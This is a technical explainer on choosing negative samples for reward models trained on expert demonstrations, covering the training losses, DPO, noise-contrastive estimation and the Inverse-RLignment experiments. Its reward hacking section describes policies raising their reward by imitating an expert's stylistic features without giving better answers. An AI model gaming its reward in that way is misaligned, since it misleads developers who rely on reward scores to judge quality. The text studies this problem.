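# Choosing negative samples for reward models trained on expert demonstrations

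## Reward models learned from demonstrations

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model, or to train the language model towards answers that score higher. Most reward models learn from preference labels, which people or another AI model produce by marking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. A label from an AI model costs less than a cent but reflects that model's biases.

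A developer can also train a reward model without preference labels, by treating expert-written answers as good and a language model's answers to the same prompts as bad. The choice of bad answers affects what the reward model learns.

### From base model to policy

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It therefore assigns a probability π(y|x) to any answer y to a prompt x, but it does not consistently answer prompts. In Lambert's example, the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a string of dates and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

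That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers gather demonstrations, which are answers written by an expert (a person or a stronger language model) and treated as good without being compared with other answers. They then produce the fine-tuned model by adjusting the base model to minimise −log π(y|x), averaged over the demonstrations.

The usual argument for going beyond SFT is distribution shift. During training the model continues the expert's partial answers, but in use it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, cite a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. They also cite newer work in which exact minimisation of the SFT loss shows no such deterioration on long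 problems, so the argument is less settled than its popularity suggests. A better reason is that a score for whole answers lets developers find and reinforce good answers that no expert wrote. The language model they improve with this score is called the policy, and it normally starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model.

### Why something must score low

A reward model trained only to score demonstrations highly can fit the data perfectly by giving every answer to every prompt the same score, whether 10 or 1,000, even if the answer is gibberish. A policy learns nothing from a reward that never varies. SFT avoids this problem because probabilities, unlike reward scores, must sum to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers that of others.

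The training data must therefore include answers whose scores training lowers, called negatives. The demonstrations are called positives. The negative generator, written q, is the model or mixture of models that generates the negatives.

Developers mostly use one of two losses. The pairwise loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons and takes a positive y⁺ and a negative y⁻ for the same prompt:

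L_pair = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the positive is preferred. If the demonstration scores 2 and the model output scores 1, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. With equal scores the loss would be 0.693, and with the two scores swapped it would be 1.313. Scores of 102 and 101 also give a loss of 0.313, because the loss depends only on the difference. The constant reward model now has a loss of 0.693 on every pair, so it no longer fits the data.

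The binary loss drops the pairing and classifies each answer separately as demonstration or model output:

L_bin = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) ) − log( 1 − σ( r(x, y⁻) ) )

With the same scores of 2 and 1, the demonstration contributes −log 0.881, or 0.127, to the binary loss, and the model output contributes −log(1 − 0.731), or 1.313, for a total of 1.440. Most of that comes from the level of the scores, since a score of 1 gives the model output a 73 per cent chance of being a demonstration. Lowering both scores by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, leaves the pairwise loss at 0.313 but cuts the binary loss to 0.948.

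A reward model that learns to distinguish demonstrations from model outputs is also called a discriminator. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) use the binary loss and take r, the input to σ, as the reward. At the optimum, r equals the logarithm of the density ratio, which is an answer's probability under the demonstrator divided by its probability under q.

### Putting the reward to use

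The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, all without changing any weights. Sun and van der Schaar compare their reward models this way because it separates the effect of the scores from the effect of a training algorithm.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which is typically the fine-tuned model:

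maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model agree. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises this objective with clipped updates, which limit how much the policy changes at each step, and uses a second network to estimate how much better than expected each token turned out. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no second network because it compares each answer's reward with the mean and spread of the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt.

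The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, while the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, B's weight is 0.1 · e², or 0.739, against 0.9 for A, and B's probability rises to 0.45. With β = 0.1, it rises to 0.9996. When β is small, the rewards therefore determine the probabilities almost entirely, including any errors in the rewards. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

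The same formula shows why the method needs negatives. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. By the formula, the log-probability of a demonstration is log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). Raising r by the same amount on every answer raises r/β and log Z equally, so the log-probability does not change. The gradient therefore pushes the reward up on demonstrations and down on answers sampled from the optimal policy. These negatives provide the normalization that raw scores lack. On this derivation, they should come from the current policy, and using any other generator needs a separate justification.

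### A reward from two language models

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the pairwise loss. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the rest into that loss and trained the policy directly on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Any policy and reference model together also define an implicit reward, β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). For example, if β is 0.1 and an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −50 under the reference model, its implicit reward is 1.0. Another answer, with log-probabilities of −48 and −45, gets −0.3. If the first answer is the preferred one, the pairwise loss is 0.241. Researchers can therefore evaluate a method as a reward model even when it does not involve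 training one, as they do with SPIN, which trains a language model against its own earlier outputs.

The implicit reward takes little compute to obtain, but DPO controls it only loosely. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues gives a toy case where the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and gives a third answer zero probability. The only comparison in the data favours the first answer over the second. DPO reaches its minimum loss once the second answer has zero probability and the first has some, so the rest can go to the third answer, which is not in the data. KL-penalised reinforcement learning cannot produce this result, because its closed-form solution multiplies by each answer's reference probability, which is zero for the third answer. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, but lowers the rejected one further.

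### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without giving better answers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor when the true reward falls below that of a chosen base policy. For a language model, the natural base policy would be the reference model. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions are safe from hacking only if one of them is constant. This exception is of little help, because a constant reward is useless and negative samples are meant to rule it out.

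With demonstrations, the training labels indicate who wrote an answer, and they reflect quality only to the extent that it correlates with authorship. If the expert favours certain verbs or a certain layout, a reward model can reach a low loss using those features alone, and a policy can then earn high reward by copying them. Sun and van der Schaar expect this problem whenever the demonstrations and the negative samples come from different kinds of model.

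### When the demonstration is not the better answer

All these pairs rest on the assumption that the demonstration is better than the model output. Zeng and colleagues, in the tutorial, call this reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, make the more precise assumption that the expert's expected reward is at least as high as that of any other policy. Their method, DITTO, adapts a language model to one person's writing from fewer than ten demonstrations.

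Demonstrations may be better than the model's samples on average, but the losses treat the demonstration as better in every pair. In a summarisation experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a model with 6.9 billion parameters wrote the demonstrations and a model with 1 billion parameters learned from them. A GPT-4-class judge preferred the small model's summary to the large one's on 24 per cent of test prompts after SFT, and on 33 per cent after training with the learned reward. If the training prompts are similar, the judge would reverse about a quarter of the labels at the start of that training and a third at the end, even though the demonstrator is the stronger model. A human labeller could have marked those pairs the other way, but collecting more pairs does not correct labels that depend only on authorship.

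Learning a reward model is harder when some demonstrations are poor. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) considers three behaviours, A, B and C, ranked from worst to best, with demonstrations of B and C. Under some losses, giving C a high score is enough to lower the total loss, so A can end up scoring higher than B. A policy that must pass through B to discover C then stays at A. The pairwise loss avoids this problem when each demonstration has its own negatives, because B must then score higher than A. But it doesn't compare B with C, and it raises the score of a mediocre demonstration just as it raises that of an excellent one.

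A policy can also outperform its demonstrator. On a harmlessness task, Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on answers from GPT-4, and independent reward models scored the fine-tuned model's answers above GPT-4's. GPT-4 had declined some of the test queries, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a reward model trained with GPT-4's answers as positives and the fine-tuned model's as negatives would learn, on average, to score the worse answer higher.

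Shaikh and colleagues offer a guarantee that a trained policy can surpass the demonstrator if, roughly, it lies close enough to the best policy for the true reward. But their pairs rest on the assumption that the expert already has the highest expected reward of any policy, in which case no policy can surpass the expert. The guarantee can therefore apply only where that assumption fails, or where a handful of demonstrations falls below the expert's usual standard.

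### Four choices about negatives

A developer usually has the demonstrations before training starts, so most of the design choices concern the negatives. The developer must first decide whether to generate them with the base model, the fine-tuned model, the current policy, or another model, and then when to refresh them with new outputs from the current policy. If the policy improves and the negatives stay the same, the reward model keeps learning to reject faults that the policy no longer has.

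When negatives are refreshed, the old ones can be discarded or kept in a store called the pool. These outputs from earlier versions of the policy are called historical negatives. Without them, the reward model may lose its ability to penalise an old fault once that fault leaves the training data. DITTO uses both recent and historical negatives. In every batch, 70 per cent of the comparisons set demonstrations against recent outputs, 20 per cent set demonstrations against outputs of earlier versions, and 10 per cent rank a later version's outputs above an earlier version's. Shaikh and colleagues found that the policy tended to improve every round, but they do not guarantee that it will.

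The remaining choice is how hard the negatives should be to distinguish from demonstrations. The gradient of the pairwise loss is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the positive's score minus the negative's. At a gap of 5 this factor is 0.007, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. Pairs that use a base model's rambling output as the negative will reach such a gap quickly. A hard negative keeps the gap small and the factor near 0.5. The factor is larger still when the model output scores above the demonstration, reaching 0.88 at a gap of −2. However, if the reward model is reasonably accurate, those are also the pairs in which the model output is most likely to be the better answer.

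## How the negatives determine the reward: noise-contrastive estimation

Training a discriminator on demonstrations and model outputs is a form of noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method that learns a probability distribution by distinguishing its samples from noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed the method in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010). In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), they worked out how the choice of noise affects it. When the negatives serve as the noise, their theory gives an exact formula for what an ideal reward model learns from a given negative generator, but only a partial answer to which generator a developer should use.

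### Learning a distribution from noise

Gutmann and Hyvärinen wanted to fit models that assign a positive number to every data point, but whose numbers do not sum to one. Dividing by the total would turn the numbers into probabilities, but for many models nobody can compute the total. Maximum likelihood can't fit the scale of the numbers as an extra parameter either, because the likelihood rises without limit as the scale grows. Similarly, a reward model trained only to score demonstrations highly can do so by giving every answer a score of 1,000.

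Noise-contrastive estimation draws noise from a known distribution q, mixes it with the data, and trains a classifier to separate the two. The classifier applies the sigmoid σ to log p_θ(y) − log q(y), where p_θ is the model being fitted. Inflating every value of p_θ makes the classifier mistake noise for data, which raises the loss. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the only optimum is the true data distribution. The optimal p_θ therefore sums to one, although training doesn't impose that constraint.

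The proof needs q to be positive wherever the data distribution is. If the data are all positive numbers and the noise consists only of negative numbers, the classifier can separate them perfectly without learning anything about how the data are distributed. Language models normally give every possible answer some probability, so they meet this condition in theory. But a developer may draw only a few negatives per prompt, and an answer the generator writes once in a million attempts will almost never be among them.

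### The ideal reward

A reward model outputs r directly, without subtracting a known log q, so it learns a ratio of two distributions instead of one distribution. Let p(y) be the probability that the demonstrator gives answer y to some fixed prompt. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the contribution of y to the average binary loss is

−p(y) · log σ(r(y)) − q(y) · log( 1 − σ(r(y)) )

Its derivative with respect to r(y) is −p(y) · (1 − σ(r(y))) + q(y) · σ(r(y)). This is zero when σ(r(y)) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)), which is the share of all copies of y that came from the demonstrator. Solving for the reward gives

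r(y) = log p(y) − log q(y)

No other answer's score appears in this equation, so the binary loss fixes the absolute level of each reward. An answer that the demonstrator and the generator write equally often gets a reward of zero. If the training data contain k negatives per demonstration, every reward falls by log k, or 2.08 for eight negatives. Gutmann and Hyvärinen avoid this shift by including k in the classifier.

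If neither the demonstrator nor the generator ever writes y, both terms of the loss for y are zero and r(y) can take any value. Its value then depends on how the network generalises from other answers. A policy trained with reinforcement learning may well produce such answers, which is one reason to keep it close to a reference model.

The pairwise loss gives nearly the same result. Consider two answers, a and b. Pairs with a as the demonstration and b as the negative occur with frequency p(a)q(b), and pairs the other way round with frequency p(b)q(a). The loss is lowest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals the first frequency divided by the sum of the two, which means

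r(a) − r(b) = log( p(a)/q(a) ) − log( p(b)/q(b) )

Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt are fixed, so the general solution is r(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(x), where c(x) can be any number for each prompt. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves this when the set of answers is finite, every answer has positive probability under both distributions, and the reward function is unrestricted.

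The free constant is usually harmless, because it drops out of best-of-N selection and GRPO, which only compare answers to the same prompt, but PPO's value network has to learn it. The constant also makes it unsafe to compare scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every answer that scores below some threshold.

Changing q, by contrast, changes the differences in reward between answers, and Ma and colleagues stress that this changes the reward itself. The formula also applies when the generator mixes current and earlier policies, with q as the probability under the mixture.

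### Three answers, two generators

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is right and well written, B is right but plain, and C is wrong. The table gives each answer's probability under the demonstrator, the base model and the fine-tuned model, followed by the ideal reward for each choice of negatives.

| Answer | Demonstrator | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Reward, base negatives | Reward, fine-tuned negatives |
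|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, well written) | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.64 | 0.34 |
| B (right, plain) | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.29 | −0.41 |
| C (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2.08 | −0.69 |

The base model is usually wrong, so a reward model trained with its outputs as negatives learns mainly to penalise wrong answers. C scores 2.37 below B, about as far as B scores below A. The fine-tuned model has already learned to avoid most wrong answers, and the most obvious remaining difference is that it produces fewer well-written answers than the demonstrator. With its outputs as negatives, B and C score almost the same. When a pair consists of B and C, B is the demonstration only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when the base model writes the negatives.

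These differences remain after GRPO standardises the rewards within a group. With one copy of each answer, the rewards from base negatives become 1.22, 0.00 and −1.23, so the update leaves the probability of B, the plain right answer, roughly unchanged. The rewards from fine-tuned negatives become 1.36, −0.35 and −1.01, so the update lowers it. The updates differ even though both reward models are ideal for their training data.

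### Matching the reference model to the negatives

Although the two sets of rewards look very different, they can lead to the same policy. Substituting the ideal reward into the closed-form solution for KL-penalised reinforcement learning gives

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( p(y) / q(y) )^(1/β)

If β = 1 and the reference model is also the negative generator, q cancels and the policy equals the demonstrator's distribution. Base negatives with the base model as reference give (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and so do fine-tuned negatives with the fine-tuned model as reference. In the second case, the near-tie between B and C does no harm because the fine-tuned model already prefers B, so the reward has to supply only the rest of the demonstrator's preference. In noise-contrastive estimation, the known log q in the classifier plays the role that the reference model plays here. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues,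 2025) ensures the match by defining the reward as a log-ratio to the model that generated the negatives.

Developers can easily break the match between the negatives and the reference model. If they train the reward model with base-model outputs as negatives, but start reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model and use it as the reference, the weights are 0.5 · 14 = 7 for A, 0.3 · 1.33 = 0.4 for B and 0.2 · 0.125 = 0.025 for C. The resulting policy is about (0.943, 0.054, 0.003), which overshoots the demonstrator because the reward corrects the base model's faults, many of which fine-tuning has already corrected. The opposite mismatch, with fine-tuned negatives and the base model as reference, gives about (0.123, 0.175, 0.702). This policy still answers wrongly 70 per cent of the time because the reward only weakly penalises a fault that its negatives seldom contained.

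The overshoot can be good or bad, depending on what the developer wants. It cuts wrong answers from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent, below the demonstrator's own rate. But it also cuts plain right answers from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and it would likewise exaggerate any verbal habit that distinguishes the demonstrator from the base model. A developer who wants to remove the mismatch can add log q(y) − log π_ref(y) to the reward if both models' probabilities are available.

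The cancellation also requires β = 1. With β = 0.5 and a matched reference, fine-tuned negatives give (0.842, 0.115, 0.043) and base negatives give (0.972, 0.026, 0.001). Multiplying the reward by β recovers the demonstrator in both cases. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the reward's scale from group to group, so we should not expect it to recover the demonstrator exactly.

### The best noise is not the data distribution

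With β = 1 and a matched reference, any q that covers the demonstrator's answers leads to the same policy given unlimited data. The choice of q therefore affects only the error due to limited data.

For large samples, Gutmann and Hyvärinen derived how the mean squared error of the fitted parameters depends on q and on k, the number of noise samples per data point. As k grows, the influence of q disappears. If the model's probabilities already sum to one, the error then approaches that of maximum likelihood, the lowest any unbiased method can reach. If q equals the data distribution, the error is 1 + 1/k times that minimum, so it is twice the minimum when k = 1 and 1.1 times when k = 10. They advised choosing noise that is easy to sample, has a computable log-probability, and resembles the data in some respect, and then using as much of it as possible.

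Many researchers took the point about resemblance further and assumed that the best noise would match the data exactly. Their intuition was that a model learns the most from the hardest classification task. Generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a discriminator cannot tell from real data, encouraged this view.

Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, showed that this is wrong for parameter estimation. They fixed the total number of samples T, counting data and noise together, on the grounds that computation is often scarcer than data. They then looked for the q that minimises the mean squared error. The general problem has no closed-form solution, but they solved it in two limits: when nearly all the samples are noise, and when q differs only infinitesimally from the data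 distribution. In both, the best noise is

q_best(y) ∝ p(y) · ‖ I⁻¹ g(y) ‖

Here g(y) is the gradient of log p_θ(y) with respect to the parameters, at their true values, and I is the Fisher information, the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ over the data. The best noise is therefore the data distribution reweighted towards points whose probability is most sensitive to the parameters. For a Gaussian with variance one and an unknown mean, g(y) is y minus the mean. The best noise has zero density at the mean, because a small shift in the mean barely changes the data density there.

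Chehab and colleagues conjecture, with an informal proof, that in the limit where nearly all the samples are data, the best noise is concentrated at a few points. In the Gaussian example, it is √2 above or below the mean. Such noise violates the condition that q must cover the data, so they treat the result as an approximation for cases with very few noise samples. When they optimised the noise numerically with equal amounts of noise and data, they found shapes similar to those in the limits. Minimising the KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions, instead of the error in the parameters, changed only the weighting, from I⁻¹ g(y) to I^(−1/2) g(y). The best proportion of noise was half when q equalled the data distribution and usually less than half otherwise.

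The best noise can be only slightly better than noise that matches the data. In the limit of nearly all noise, the reduction in error equals the variance of ‖I⁻¹ g(y)‖ over the data, divided by T. For the Gaussian mean this is (1 − 2/π)/T, or 0.36/T. With ten noise samples per data point, the total error is about 12.1/T, so the best noise would reduce it by roughly 3 per cent. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen (2023), in *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, also concluded that the gain can be modest. Sampling from the best noise is harder than sampling from the data, because it requires knowing the distribution being learned. They found that noise matching the data is optimal in one case, when the normalising constant is the only unknown.

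For reward models, these results weaken the argument for making negatives as hard as possible to distinguish from demonstrations, but not the argument against very distant negatives. They don't provide a practical alternative, since nobody can calculate the Fisher score of an unknown demonstrator.

### Negatives that are too far away

Under the binary loss, as under the pairwise loss, an answer that the reward model already classifies confidently and correctly has almost no further effect on training. If the base model's outputs run on without stopping, the reward model can classify almost every answer correctly by checking only whether the text stops. Little gradient then remains for learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

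Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the resulting failure the density-chasm problem. The classifier is almost perfectly accurate but estimates the density ratio poorly. In their experiments the problem appeared once the KL divergence from the data to the noise exceeded about 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). One test used two Gaussians centred on zero, with standard deviations of one millionth and one. The classifier had the correct form and a single unknown parameter, which they set by grid search, so the error could not come from a bad model or a bad optimiser. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far from the truth, and sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. The divergence in this test is only about 13 nats, so the problem can also occur below 20.

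Language models can easily reach such divergences, because the KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers adds up token by token. An average of 0.1 nats per token gives 30 nats over a 300-token answer. In the example with three answers, the divergence from the demonstrator is only 1.70 nats for the base model and 0.09 for the fine-tuned model, so the chasm does not arise. It is uncertain how far the threshold applies to reward models, since Rhodes and colleagues worked with Gaussians and images, and a reward model can rank answers correctly even when its ratios are inaccurate.

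More data would not solve the whole problem. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) models the data and noise as two Gaussians with variance one and means a distance R apart, with unlimited samples. If training starts with the model equal to the noise, the loss begins at log 2, or 0.693. At the optimum it is about e^(−R²/8), which for R = 10 is roughly four millionths. Around the optimum lies a wide region where the gradient is exponentially small in R². Gradient descent with standard step sizes therefore needs exponentially many steps to get close to the optimum. Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps, also needs exponentially many.

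Liu and colleagues propose normalised gradient descent, which takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is. With this method, the number of steps in the Gaussian example grows only polynomially with R. Replacing the logarithmic loss with an exponential one extends the guarantee to a broader family of distributions, although the new loss can be numerically unstable when data and noise are far apart. Developers usually train reward models with Adam, which also rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so the result for plain gradient descent does not apply directly to these models. However, rescaling cannot fix the difficulty in the experiment with 10,000 samples, which was that the samples lacked the necessary information.

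Telescoping is the remedy of Rhodes and colleagues. They build a chain of intermediate distributions between the data and the noise, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios:

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_(m−1)/p_m)

In the test with two Gaussians, telescoping with 100 samples beat a single classifier with 100,000. On images of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise alone needed 2.01 bits per pixel to describe the data. A single classifier lowered this only to 1.99, while telescoping lowered it to 1.35. Telescoping was almost unnecessary when the noise came from a neural network that modelled the images well. That noise alone needed 1.12 bits per pixel, compared with 1.10 for a single classifier and 1.09 for telescoping.

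Rhodes and colleagues create intermediate samples by blending two data points or by swapping some of their components. Splicing two answers together in this way would produce text that a classifier could reject as incoherent. A more natural chain for language runs from the base model through the fine-tuned model to the demonstrator:

log( p / q_base ) = log( p / q_tuned ) + log( q_tuned / q_base )

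For answer A, this is 2.64 = 0.34 + 2.30. Only the first term needs a reward model, because a developer can compute the second from the two language models' probabilities. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) points out that every ratio in a telescoping chain contributes its own estimation error, so computing the second term instead of estimating it removes that term's error.

### Negatives that are too close

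Moving q towards the demonstrator shrinks the differences between rewards, and small differences take more data to detect. Imagine estimating the gap between B and C simply by counting answers in n demonstrations and n negatives for the prompt. The estimate has a variance of approximately

( 1/p(B) + 1/p(C) + 1/q(B) + 1/q(C) ) / n

This comes to 22.9/n with base negatives and 23.3/n with fine-tuned negatives, so the two estimates are about equally precise. But the gap is 2.37 with base negatives and only 0.29 with fine-tuned ones. For the gap to be twice its standard error, n must be about 16 with base negatives (where the approximation is rough) and about 1,130 with fine-tuned negatives. A real reward model shares information across prompts and would not need that many answers to each one, but the smaller gap would still be harder to detect.

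How much the disadvantage matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. With a matched reference and β = 1, an error of 0.3 in the gap between B and C changes the policy's odds between them by the same factor whichever negatives the reward model was trained on. In best-of-N selection, the reference model's probabilities don't affect the choice, so the same error can make the reward model trained on fine-tuned negatives score C above B, while the one trained on base negatives would still score B well above C.

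### Estimating a density and ranking answers

The formula for the ideal reward and the need for negatives that cover the relevant answers both apply fully to reward models. The results on optimal noise apply much less well. That noise is chosen to minimise the error in estimating a distribution, assuming that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right and that the sample is large. A reward model, however, has to rank answers written by the policy. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but a small error between two close answers can reverse their order. Chehab and colleagues chose estimation error as their measure because it allows general results. They note that when a classifier serves some other purpose, the best design depends on that purpose.

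Where the errors fall also matters. The reward model is trained on answers from the demonstrator or the negative generator, and the policy may write others. Negatives from the current policy provide training data on the kind of answers the reward model will have to score. The error formulas don't include this advantage, because they measure how well the fitted model matches the demonstrator.

A reward that estimates the density ratio perfectly can still rank answers badly. For example, the policy that overshot the demonstrator gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.943, 0.054 and 0.003. If its outputs are used as new negatives, the ideal rewards become −0.30 for A, 1.31 for B and 3.39 for C. C, the wrong answer, now scores highest because the demonstrator gives it 10 per cent of the time and the policy hardly ever does.

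## Base-model or fine-tuned negatives: the Inverse-RLignment comparison

Noise-contrastive estimation does not specify whether a developer should take negatives from the base model or the fine-tuned model. Sun and van der Schaar tried both, with GPT-4's answers as the demonstrations. On the task whose results they tabulate, both of the resulting reward models picked answers that scored below the fine-tuned model's average. The reward model that worked used the fine-tuned model's outputs as positives, instead of the demonstrations, and the base model's outputs as negatives.

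### Three pairings

The labels in this table put the positive first.

| Pairing | Positives | Negatives | Predicted risk of learning the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo/Base | GPT-4 demonstrations | Base-model outputs | High |
| Demo/Tuned | GPT-4 demonstrations | Fine-tuned outputs | Higher |
| Tuned/Base | Fine-tuned outputs | Base-model outputs | Low |

The predictions assume that a reward model may learn to recognise GPT-4's verbs and layout instead of good answers. Fine-tuning brings the small model closer to GPT-4 in quality, so the reward model relies more on these incidental differences to tell their answers apart. Sun and van der Schaar therefore expected Demo/Tuned to do worse than Demo/Base. Tuned/Base should suffer least, because the fine-tuned model is the base model with adjusted weights and the two share most of their patterns of wording and layout.

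The weak step is the assumption that fine-tuning closes the gap in quality but leaves the gap in style. SFT raises the probability of every token in the demonstrations, including the verbs GPT-4 uses most, and a small model may well learn verbs and layout sooner than knowledge. In that case the style gap would shrink faster than the quality gap, and Demo/Tuned could be better than Demo/Base.

### The experiment

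GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations by completing unfinished dialogues from the Harmless and Helpful parts of an Anthropic dataset. Its content filter blocked many of the Harmless prompts, so 42,500 prompts yielded 25,600 demonstrations, and the most dangerous requests are probably underrepresented. The 43,800 Helpful prompts yielded 42,700 demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Harmless demonstrations and Gemma 2B on the Helpful ones.

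Each reward model then picked the best of N answers from the fine-tuned model, and publicly available reward models not used in training scored the picks. For comparison, the experiment included a reward model trained on the dataset's human preference labels. The experiment capped answers at 48 tokens on Harmless and 128 on Helpful, the average demonstration lengths, so a reward model could not win simply by choosing very long answers.

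An appendix gives the Harmless figures. The win rates below are against a single answer that the model generated deterministically. The last row uses a reward computed directly from the two language models' probabilities, with no reward model.

| Reward | Win rate, N = 2 | Win rate, N = 10 | Win rate, N = 50 | Average score, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo/Base | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 1.330 |
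| Demo/Tuned | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% | 1.306 |
| Tuned/Base | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 2.333 |
| Human preferences | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 2.058 |
| Log-ratio, untrained | 62.6% | 77.4% | 83.5% | 2.383 |

The win rates for Demo/Base and Demo/Tuned fall by more than half as N grows. A reward model that had learned nothing useful would pick at random, and its win rate would stay flat. These two reward models therefore give higher scores to answers that the outside model scores low, so the answers they select get worse as N grows. The fine-tuned model averages 1.785 without any selection, well above the average with either reward model at N = 50.

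The results only weakly support the prediction that Demo/Tuned would be the worse of the two. Demo/Tuned scores lower at every N, but each gap is smaller than the sum of the two reported margins of error.

GPT-4 also judged some of the selected answers. It compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. Against the fine-tuned model's answers, the Tuned/Base selections won 67.7 per cent of comparisons and lost 17.6 per cent on Harmless, and won 93.2 per cent and lost 2.9 per cent on Helpful. The Tuned/Base reward model, built without preference labels, also roughly matched the one trained on human comparisons. Against that model's selections, its own won 42.2 per cent and lost 22.7 per cent on Harmless, but won 31.8 per cent and lost 38.3 per cent on Helpful.

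A weakness of these judgements is that GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations and may favour answers that resemble its own. That would help Tuned/Base against a reward model trained on human preferences. It is also unclear how strongly the test optimised against the reward models. Sun and van der Schaar put the selected answers at about 10 nats of KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, but best-of-N selection can produce at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000, the setting for which they quote running times.

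GPT-4 did not judge the selections of Demo/Base or Demo/Tuned, so the ranking of the three pairings depends only on the outside reward models. No human checked whether the answers these models scored low were really worse.

### Was the source to blame?

A simpler explanation for the Harmless result, at least for Demo/Tuned, is that its positives scored slightly lower on average than its negatives (1.704 against 1.785). This explains Demo/Base less well, because the base model's outputs were presumably worse than GPT-4's. It also doesn't explain why Tuned/Base did best on Helpful, where GPT-4's answers scored higher than the fine-tuned model's.

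Having trained on the kind of answers it later had to rank doesn't seem to explain why Tuned/Base won, because Demo/Tuned also trained on the fine-tuned model's outputs, as negatives, and came last. Neither this objection nor the previous one refutes the argument about sources. However, the experiment did not vary the source while holding quality fixed, as it could have by, for instance, taking demonstrations from a larger model of the same family.

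Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some independent evidence in *More is Less*. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on safety prompts, using GPT-4o's answers as positives and each model's own answers as negatives. A linear classifier separated the two almost perfectly, and the training loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers harmful on 30 to 66 per cent of the test attacks. When both answers came from the model itself and a reward model ranked them, the range was 1 to 29 per cent. The source of the positives made almost no difference on general benchmarks.

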